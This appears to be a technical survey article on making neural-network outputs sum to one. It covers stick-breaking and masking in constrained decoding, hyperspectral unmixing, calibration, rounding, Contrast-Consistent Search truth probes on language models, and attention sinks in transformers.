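Stick-breaking instead starts with a stick of length one, breaks off a piece for forest, breaks off part of the remainder for cropland and leaves the rest for water. *Unsupervised Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images Accounting for Endmember Variability* (2014) uses two numbers t₁ and t₂ between 0 and 1, with shares of 1 − t₁, t₁(1 − t₂) and t₁t₂. Setting t₁ = 1/2 and t₂ = 1/3 gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The only remaining constraint is that each number stays within its own range, which suited that paper's random sampling procedure. The drawback is that the order of the classes matters. If both numbers start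 at 1/2, the shares start at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so the first class gets a larger starting share that nothing in the data justifies.

All of these layers guarantee the same constraint, so the choice among them depends on how they train and whether zeros are plausible. In *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2023) compared softmax, a projection layer, and a layer that starts from a point inside the simplex and moves along a line without crossing the boundary. They used 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. With cross-entropy, all three layers learned the task and softmax learned it fastest, which they attribute to the logarithm in the loss cancelling softmax's exponential. With hinge loss, which has no logarithm, softmax was again fastest but settled on a worse solution. The test was small and didn't include penalty terms, but it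 suggests choosing the layer and the loss together.

### Masking options that cannot occur

A designer sometimes knows that an option is impossible for a particular input, for example because a survey found no open water near the pixel. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines masking as adding minus infinity to the logit of an impossible option and zero to the others. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the output for water is exactly zero. Forest and cropland keep the same ratio to each other and become 0.60 and 0.40.

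Masking every option with minus infinity makes the softmax denominator zero. Some programs use a large negative number such as −10,000 instead, which avoids the error message but causes a fault that is harder to notice. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the layer returns ordinary-looking shares for options that the designer had ruled out.

Masking is most widely used in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a program draws the next token from them. In constrained decoding, the program also works out which tokens could still lead to an output of the required form, such as a valid database query, and masks the rest.

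*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that an output generated with masking has the required form if generation finishes. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking does not guarantee that generation will finish, or that a generated program will be correct. If a length limit cuts the output short, the result may be an invalid fragment.

### How masking distorts whole sequences

Masking a single choice preserves the proportions among the remaining options, but masking a sequence of choices generally does not. Suppose a model labels a satellite pixel with two words, and the permitted labels are "sea ice", "bare soil" and "bare rock". For the first word, the model gives "sea" a probability of 0.6 and "bare" 0.4. After "sea", it gives "water" 0.9 and "ice" 0.1, and after "bare", it gives "soil" and "rock" 0.5 each.

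Both first words can begin a permitted label, so the mask removes neither at the first step, and "sea" comes up 60% of the time. At the second step the mask removes "water", which leaves only "ice".

| Label | Model's own probability | Same proportions, permitted labels only | Masking word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea water (forbidden) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea ice | 0.06 | 0.130 | 0.60 |
| Bare soil | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |
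| Bare rock | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |

The model gave "sea ice" the lowest probability of the four labels, and masking made it the most likely. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that masking divides a sequence's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each of its steps. For "sea ice" those totals are 1 and 0.1, so its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.6. Sequences gain the most when they include a step where the model gave most of the probability to forbidden tokens.

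*AdapTrack* (2025) aims for the probabilities in the table's middle column, where permitted sequences keep the proportions the model gave them. This requires multiplying each candidate token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a permitted sequence. That chance is 0.1 for "sea" and 1 for "bare", which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after renormalizing. Real grammars have far too many continuations to calculate this chance by adding up their probabilities.

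Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, measured the distortion and trained a small model to estimate the missing factor. They used Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023, and 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. With plain masking, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged about 0.16. The sea-ice example scores 0.48 with natural logarithms, so distortion of that size does occur in practice, though several of the grammars showed hardly any.

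Their correction, a logistic regression on the parser's current state and the candidate token, reduced the average to about 0.04 and improved results on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking. On one of four database-query tasks, the correction raised the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375.

A faithful distribution is not the same as a correct answer, though. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for fixed preceding reasoning, masking the final answer generally improves performance because it removes invalid answers and moves their probability to valid ones. Neither approach would help much in the sea-ice example, because the model's best guess is open water and none of the permitted labels means that.

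### Softmax and penalties in unmixing

Unmixing is a good setting for comparing softmax with a penalty because researchers were using both in 2026. Dabier and colleagues use softmax to make the shares non-negative and sum to one. The sum can differ from one during training, however, because they apply dropout after the softmax, setting each value to zero with a probability of 5%. In the usual implementation, dropout also divides the surviving values by 0.95, so the shares sum to 1.05 when nothing drops out and to less than one when a large share does. After training, dropout is inactive and the shares sum to one.

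Li, Guo and Zeng (2026), in *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-Asymptotic Analysis*, combine a softmax and a penalty in one network. The softmax produces basic shares, and a correction then increases each share by at most κ times its square, to allow for light that bounces between materials. Only the penalty keeps the corrected sum near one. κ starts at 0.05, so the sum can be at most 1.05 at first, but training can change κ. On benchmarks where the materials mix linearly, they report much the same results when κ starts at zero, where the shares are those of the softmax alone. Those shares already sum to one and incur no penalty, so this test does not compare softmax with a penalty.

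Guan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Interpretable Hyperspectral Unmixing Framework with Fixed Endmember Prior and Structured Residual Refinement*, do compare a soft sum constraint with a hard one. Their method first picks the spectra of the pure materials from the image and then holds them fixed, errors included. An optimizer, with no trained network involved, finds non-negative shares that reproduce each pixel's spectrum. The soft version adds a penalty on the sum, and the hard version projects the shares onto the simplex. The error below is the root mean square error of the shares:

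| Scene | Error, penalty | Error, projection | Mean violation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.324 | 0.390 | 0.55 |
| Samson | 0.406 | 0.447 | 0.31 |
| Jasper Ridge | 0.421 | 0.461 | 0.34 |

The penalty gave lower errors on all three scenes. Its advantage was largest in pixels where the fixed spectra fitted badly. This supports their explanation that with the wrong spectra, even the true shares cannot reproduce the pixel, so a solver that must keep the sum at one distorts the shares to compensate.

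The experiment in effect compares a hard sum constraint with almost none, which limits what one can conclude from it. With the penalty, the mean violation was 0.55, so the shares in a typical pixel added up to something like 0.45 or 1.55. Guan and colleagues also ran a solver with no sum condition, and its errors were 0.327, 0.406 and 0.421, nearly the same as with the penalty.

The errors are also very large. With four materials, as in Urban and Jasper Ridge, assigning each material a quarter of every pixel would give an error of at most 0.433, provided the reference shares sum to one. On Jasper Ridge, the projection's error was above 0.433 and the penalty's was only slightly below it. Such a poor model of the pixel is reason to doubt the sum condition too, as with the road missing from the class list.

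Results from Dabier and colleagues suggest that the spectra matter more than how the sum is imposed. They tested a classical method that also fixes the spectra in advance and forces the shares to sum to one. On their version of the Urban scene, with six materials, its squared error was 1.29 times the sum of the squared true shares, which is worse than predicting zero for every share. Their softmax network, which adjusts the spectra during training and also uses neighbouring pixels, had an error of 0.15 on the same measure. Both methods satisfy the constraint exactly, so the constraint cannot explain the almost ninefold difference.

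None of these experiments compares the same network trained once with softmax and once with a penalty. That comparison would be easy to run, and without it the unmixing results mainly show that a sum constraint can do harm when the rest of the model is wrong.

### Calibration and "none of these"

When the classes are mutually exclusive, people read softmax outputs as probabilities. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 64% of the pixels it gives a 64% chance of forest are forest. Summing to one does not ensure this. Doubling the example's logits raises the output for forest from 0.50 to 0.64 without changing which class comes first, and although both sets of outputs sum to one, at most one set can be calibrated.

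The loss pushes a network towards calibration, since expected cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the true frequencies. But a network that has memorized its training examples can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits, which makes it overconfident on new examples. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number chosen on examples held out from training. The outputs still sum to one. Sparsemax needs particular care because it can give a class a probability of exactly zero, which means the class is impossible, and dividing the logits may not make that probability positive.

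Softmax also cannot express that none of the options fits. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8.8, −9.2 and −9.9 give exactly the same shares as 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Even if all three logits were low for a pixel of bare road, the output would not show it.

Adding an "other" class helps if the training data contain good examples of it, but these are hard to collect when "other" means everything the designer didn't think of. The alternative is to drop the requirement that the outputs sum to one. *Hyperspectral unmixing for Raman spectroscopy via physics-constrained autoencoders* (2024), which separates the spectra of mixed chemicals, offers softmax, which keeps the shares nonnegative and makes them sum to one, and another final function that only keeps each share between about 0 and 1. With the second function, a low total can signal a missing ingredient,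 though it could equally come from an ordinary error.

### Rounding

A hard constraint holds only up to numerical error, and for softmax the size of that error depends on the number format. The largest number that half precision, a 16-bit format, can store is 65,504, so the exponential of any logit above about 11.1 overflows. Programs avoid this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. This doesn't change the softmax outputs in exact arithmetic, and it keeps every exponential at or below one.

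Very small exponentials then round to zero. This happens in half precision when a logit is more than about 17 below the largest, and in 32-bit arithmetic when the gap is more than about 104. A computed softmax can therefore contain exact zeros, and a program that takes their logarithms gets minus infinity. Cross-entropy code usually avoids this by computing the logarithm of the share directly from the logits, as zᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials.

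Rounding also affects the sum. The format bfloat16, common in training large networks, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Its closest value to 1/3 is 171/512, so three equal shares add up to 513/512, an error of about 0.002. In 32-bit arithmetic the error is about 0.00000003. Rounding the finished shares to bfloat16 changes each by at most 0.4% of its value, apart from extremely small ones, so the total is off by at most about 0.4% even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

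Adding up the exponentials in bfloat16 would cause a far larger error. The format has no value between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. With 1,000 equal logits, each exponential is 1 after the shift, and a running total stops at 256 instead of reaching 1,000. Every share is then 1/256, and the shares sum to 3.9. Keeping the running total in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding only the finished shares avoids this error.

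## Probes that give a statement and its negation probabilities summing to one

Softmax makes outputs sum to one when a network computes all of them from the same input, but sometimes the outputs that should sum to one come from separate inputs. For example, a classifier that reads one text at a time can give both "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" a probability of 0.9. This problem comes up when researchers try to use a language model's internal activations to determine whether a statement is true.

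As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe puts a weighted sum of the activations through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

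p(x) = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the vector of activations for the text x, w is the vector of the probe's weights, and b is an intercept. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probability depends only on how far h lies along it.

Training a probe normally requires statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would still work where people cannot judge the answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which they introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaces the labels with the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.

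### Contrast-Consistent Search

CCS trains a probe in four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
2. Run the language model on both and record the activations of the last token, h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract the average of all the h⁺ from each h⁺, and the average of all the h⁻ from each h⁻. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
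4. Choose w and b to minimize the average over all questions of (p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The loss includes a soft constraint, the squared difference between one and the sum of each pair's probabilities. This isn't enough on its own, because a probe with weights w = 0 and bias b = 0 satisfies it exactly by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The loss also has a confidence term, which adds 0.25 per question for that probe and approaches zero only when at least one statement in each pair gets a probability near zero. The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because a probe could minimise it by giving every statement a probability near zero. Together, the two terms favour giving one statement in each pair a probability near one and the other a probability near zero.

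If a probe returns the same probability k for every statement, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k². This is smallest at k = 0.4, where the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 0.8. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues regard this downward bias as a quirk and correct it with a symmetric confidence term, which is small when either probability is near zero or one.

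Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because reversing the signs of w and b swaps the two answers. The team scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the higher accuracy. The method therefore used labels for this one choice, and no probe could score below 50%.

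### The difference probe

Suppose w·h⁺ = 1.5 and w·h⁻ = 0.3, with no intercept. The probe gives the two statements probabilities of 0.82 and 0.57, which sum to 1.39. For its final answer, CCS averages p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.62 for "Yes" and 0.38 for "No". This averaging is a projection, since it subtracts half the excess from each probability. CCS therefore penalizes violations of the constraint during training and corrects any that remain afterwards, so its final answers sum to one. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the same averaging.

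A probe can instead build in the constraint by applying the sigmoid to the difference between the activations:

p(x⁺) = σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻)) and p(x⁻) = σ(w·(h⁻ − h⁺)).

The sigmoid's two arguments are z and −z. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(−z) = 1/(1 + exp(z)) by exp(−z) gives exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)), which is 1 − σ(z), so the probabilities sum to one for every w. In the example, z = 1.2 gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. A softmax over the logits 1.5 and 0.3 gives the same probabilities, so a question with more than two answers needs only a softmax with one logit per answer.

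The formulas can't include an intercept. If both added b = 1 inside the sigmoid, a statement and its negation with identical activations would each get a probability of 0.73, and the two would sum to 1.46.

With the constraint built in, the consistency term is always zero and has no effect on training. This leaves only the confidence term, which always shrinks as w gets longer, because every probability moves closer to zero or one. A long enough w in almost any direction therefore brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the designer fixes the length of w, the loss is lower for directions along which the differences h⁺ − h⁻ are large, whatever those differences represent.

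CCS itself behaves in much the same way. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b, an open language model from 2023, removing each term of the loss in turn. On five datasets where the full loss gave accuracies of 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. Ruling out the all-0.5 solution by other means didn't help the consistency term, which then gave 58% to 74%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and these directions often separated true statements from false ones.

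Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction along which h⁺ − h⁻ varies most, its top principal component, and answering by the sign of the difference along it. This reached 70.1%, about one point below CCS, without a consistency term. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) scores all its linear probes, including those trained with the CCS loss, by the difference along the probe's direction. These methods use the raw difference or its sign, and applying a sigmoid to the difference would give two probabilities that sum to one.

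A difference probe needs both a statement and its negation each time it is used, so someone has to write the negation and the language model has to run twice per question. CCS has the same requirements because it averages its results for the two statements, whereas an ordinary probe can score a single sentence on its own.

Subtraction also removes anything the two activations share, including any sign that the question has no answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which are neither true nor false in the same sense, and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give the political claims scores in the middle. They measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds of claim. Every method that used no labels for these tasks scored below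 60%.

### Why arbitrary features satisfy the constraint

CCS rests on the idea that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, consider a probe that gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 where the rule gives "yes", and the reverse where it gives "no". Every pair sums to one and its smaller probability is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

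The other theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. A pair that summed to 1.1 now sums to 0.9, so the squared violation is the same, and so is the symmetric confidence term. Therefore, for any probe and any pattern of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

Ten questions, each with a statement and its negation, give twenty statements, which a classifier can label true or false in about a million ways. Requiring exactly one true statement in each pair excludes all but 1,024 of these labelings. Only one of the remaining labelings is correct, and the constraint gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

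As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems establish only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. On the training questions, though, requiring the probe to be linear often rules out little. If there are fewer questions than activations and the differences h⁺ − h⁻ vary independently apart from the centring, one can solve for a w that produces any set of answers containing at least one "yes" and one "no". Schouten and Bloem note that training sets can easily be that small. The probe's answers to new questions depend on what the language model represents prominently.

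### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to test which feature the methods find. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained 50 probes per method from different random starting points. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two methods that group the differences h⁺ − h⁻ all did well.

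They then randomly ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. The two grouping methods separated the prompts by the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy and others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

The added word appears in both texts of a pair, and if "Banana" shifted h⁺ and h⁻ equally, subtracting one from the other would cancel the shift. The grouping methods used only these differences, yet the word still affected their results, so it must have changed how the activations for "positive" differ from those for "negative". Subtracting the overall averages removes the typical difference between the two labels but leaves the part that depends on the added word.

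A more realistic distraction was a sentence giving a randomly chosen view held by a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's view accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may not represent her opinion, since detecting whether the word in her sentence matches the label at the end would give the same results.

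In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. The grouping methods stayed accurate in this experiment.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, Alice's view had to appear several times before the effect was clear.

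### Replies and later tests

One reply is that truth is often the most prominent feature when nobody deliberately adds a distracting one. Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% across all their datasets. A feature specific to reviews would not explain that result. This is evidence about ordinary datasets, but it doesn't show how to detect an unplanned distraction without labels.

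Collin Burns, who led that work, also argued that a language model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there may be very many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each such set of beliefs can be consistent under negation. Neither side has counted these features, so the disagreement is unresolved.

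Schouten and Bloem see CCS's ability to find features other than truth as partly an advantage, because it makes the method useful for studying those features. They replace CCS training with a direct calculation that ranks directions by how consistently the two activations of a pair are opposite. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, 30 CCS probes had a median accuracy of 55% and a maximum of 68%. The ranking doesn't show what a direction represents, so people had to read the examples to learn that the top-ranked direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. After someone cut into a queue, for example, "I confronted him" scored at one end and "I smiled at him" at the other. The second-ranked direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy.

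*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractions by sorting the activations into clusters and centring each cluster separately. If the clusters matched "Banana" and "Shed", centring would subtract the effect of the word. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their tests and report that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

Their own tests used Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024. When they added a character to mathematics problems who agreed with one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation cut most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is. They also tested political statements whose factual accuracy was unrelated to their leaning. Even when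 the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the leaning more closely than the accuracy. This included methods based on prompting, so the problem isn't specific to probes or to the sum constraint.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had reported earlier that the balance of correct and incorrect claims in the training data also matters. If every training claim is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, so the centring step should remove information about truth along with information about the final word. CCS did much worse in that case. But when every claim was incorrect, it did at least as well as with balanced data, which this reasoning doesn't explain.

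Labels do not always solve the problem either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained supervised probes on cases where the prescribed answer was always true, then tested them on cases where it was false. The chance that these probes scored a random true item higher than a random false one averaged 0.006, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means they had learned to detect the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same measure, though they also had about twice as many examples. Truth and the prescribed answer both satisfy the sum constraint, so a difference probe would also need training examples in which the two disagree, with labels showing which one to follow.

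## Attention weights that must sum to one

Transformers also use softmax internally, to set how much each token draws on the others. These attention weights sum to one only because of the softmax formula, not because they are parts of a real whole, as land shares are. Designers can therefore drop the constraint if it causes problems.

The component in question is the attention head. A layer has many of them, 64 in the two open models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes. To update one token, a head works as follows:

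1. Three learned matrices turn each token's activations into three vectors, called its query, key and value.
2. The score of token j is the dot product of the current token's query q with the key kⱼ, divided by the square root of the number of entries d in each: zⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights w₁, …, wₙ.
4. The output is the weighted average of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ.

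The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the token's activations. In a model that generates text from left to right, each head's weighted average covers only the current token and those before it.

Some attention heads are useful only occasionally. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Google's open language model Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. At other positions it has nothing useful to retrieve, but its weights must still sum to one.

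### One head with three low scores

Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each because none of their keys match the query. The exponential of −4 is 0.0183 and the three exponentials sum to 0.0549, so each weight is 1/3. Three scores of 4 would give the same weights. If the values are the single numbers 2, 4 and 6, the output is 4, and no set of scores could bring it below 2.

The simplest way to relax the rule is to add 1 to the denominator:

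wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Each weight is then 0.0183/1.0549, or 0.0174. The weights total 0.052 and the output is 0.21. With three scores of 4, the total would be 0.994, so the extra term has little effect when a head's scores are high. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) states that lowering all the scores together reduces the total weight under this formula, but never under ordinary softmax.

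Ordinary softmax can produce the same output if we add a fourth token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. Since exp(0) = 1, the denominator is again 1.0549. The fourth token takes the remaining weight of 0.948 and adds nothing to the output. Trained transformers do something very similar with the first token of the text.

### The attention sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* for a token that receives a large weight regardless of its meaning. They saw heavy weights on the first token in every layer of Llama-2-7B above the bottom two. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text in the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in image and multimodal models too.

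The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. It also resembles the fourth token of the example. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's value vector in LLaMA3-8B is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the output.

Xiao and colleagues found the effect while trying to save memory by discarding old tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, which is lower for better predictions. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The worked example shows why the damage is so large. Deleting the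 fourth token in that example raises each of the other weights from 0.017 to 0.333, so the head adds 19 times as much irrelevant information.

### Testing the sum-to-one explanation

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to the sum-to-one rule. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models of about 60 million parameters with different attention formulas. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight exceeded 0.3.

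| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of each score | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid of each score, divided by the total | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

The two sigmoid versions differ only in whether the weights are divided by their total to make them sum to one, and the attention sinks returned with the division. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoids without this division cut the share of sink heads from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. Weights that don't sum to one have no natural scale, so the team divided them by their total when counting sinks, but only for that measurement.

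In the last row of the table, the sink moved to the extra key, where 73% of heads had one. When the team gave that key a large fixed value vector instead of zero, the sink mostly returned to the first token. This fits the idea that training puts attention weight where it has little effect on the output.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a simple task in which a model must respond to a trigger token, a softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at every position except the trigger. A model that replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, solved the task without a sink.

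The rule alone isn't enough to produce a sink, though. Gu and colleagues saw no sinks in softmax models that had too little training data, and Barbero and colleagues saw almost none in models trained on stretches of only 128 tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed almost all of the sink from a tiny model by changing only its training objective. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink, which goes too far given what happened when Gu and colleagues changed only the division. More likely, the training task creates a need for heads that sometimes do nothing, and a sink is the easiest way to get them under softmax.

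### An extra term in the denominator

Xiao and colleagues credit the formula with the extra 1 to Evan Miller, who proposed it in 2023. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with it, but the model still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 18.01 when it kept four of them and 29,214 when it kept none. An ordinary softmax model had perplexities of 18.05 and 27.87 in the same two cases.

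*From Attention to Activation* reports more favourable results. It found that popular models give the first token the largest weight in 98% of their heads, and it proposes the same formula as a remedy. In GPT-2-style models trained with the formula, the first token no longer dominated. It is unclear why the results differ so much.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace the fixed 1 with a term that each head learns:

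wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(s) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

A head with a high s contributes little unless its scores are also high. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) initializes s to 0, so each head begins with the extra 1, which training then adjusts.

The best direct test of the learned term comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Most layers in that design use a sliding window, in which each token draws only on the latest 128. Xiaomi trained a 32-billion-parameter model of this kind with and without the term:

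| Benchmark | Without learned term | With learned term |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The learned term may help most in sliding-window attention. Far into a text, the first token is outside the window, and Gu and colleagues found that the earliest token inside a window doesn't usually become a sink in its place, whereas the learned term gives the head an alternative at every position.

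*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) argues that a head has limited control over its total weight because s is the same for every input. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores, the weight exp(zᵢ)/(exp(s) + Z) equals the ordinary softmax weight exp(zᵢ)/Z multiplied by Z/(exp(s) + Z). This factor is the head's total weight, and it equals σ(log Z − s), where σ is the sigmoid function. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence. For three scores of −4 and s = 0, log Z is −2.90 and the factor is 0.052, as before. The total therefore depends on the input, but the same scores determine both the total and how the head divides it.

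The learned term has not removed sinks from gpt-oss altogether. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that they rise and fall from layer to layer in the 20-billion-parameter version, probably because its layers alternate between attending to a window of the text and attending to all of it. The paper's hypothesis is that a sink on a real token can also add a constant vector to the output. The learned term cannot do that because it has no value vector.

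### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention drops the shared denominator and computes each weight separately:

wⱼ = σ(zⱼ + b), with b = −log n for a text of n tokens.

The three scores of −4 then give weights of 0.006 each, or 0.018 in total. The term b matters because the total can also exceed one. If all scores are near zero at the start of training, a sigmoid without b gives each of 4,096 tokens a weight of about 0.5, for a total of about 2,048. With b, each weight is about 1/4,097 and the total is close to one.

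Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, identify these large early outputs as the main reason earlier attempts performed worse than softmax. They also prove universal approximation for transformers with sigmoid attention, so dropping the sum-to-one rule does not limit which functions these models can approximate.

In their billion-parameter language models, sigmoid attention matched softmax on texts of 2,048 tokens, with average benchmark scores of 49.5% and 49.4%. At 4,096 tokens, training became slightly unstable and sigmoid scored 48.2% against softmax's 49.2%. Adding a normalization layer after attention fixed this. With that layer in both versions, sigmoid scored 50.2% against 49.4%, and in 7-billion-parameter models it scored 59.6% against 59.0%, with training steps 1.13 times as fast. However, the extra layer rescales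 the attention output to a standard size, which partly removes sigmoid attention's ability to output almost nothing.

### A gate after attention

A gate leaves softmax alone and shrinks its result. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, multiply each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × σ(xW),

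where x holds the current token's activations and W is a learned matrix. In the example, a gate of 0.05 turns the output of 4 into 0.2. The weights still sum to one, as *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the hard constraint survives but no longer forces the head to contribute.

Qiu and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens with different gates:

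| Gate | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each entry of each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The restricted gate can halve a head's output but cannot reduce it to zero, and it left the sink almost unchanged. This is good evidence that sinks compensate for the lack of a way to turn a head off.

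This result is weaker evidence that sinks harm predictions, because the shared gate left a large sink and still achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between two otherwise consecutive linear steps in every head.

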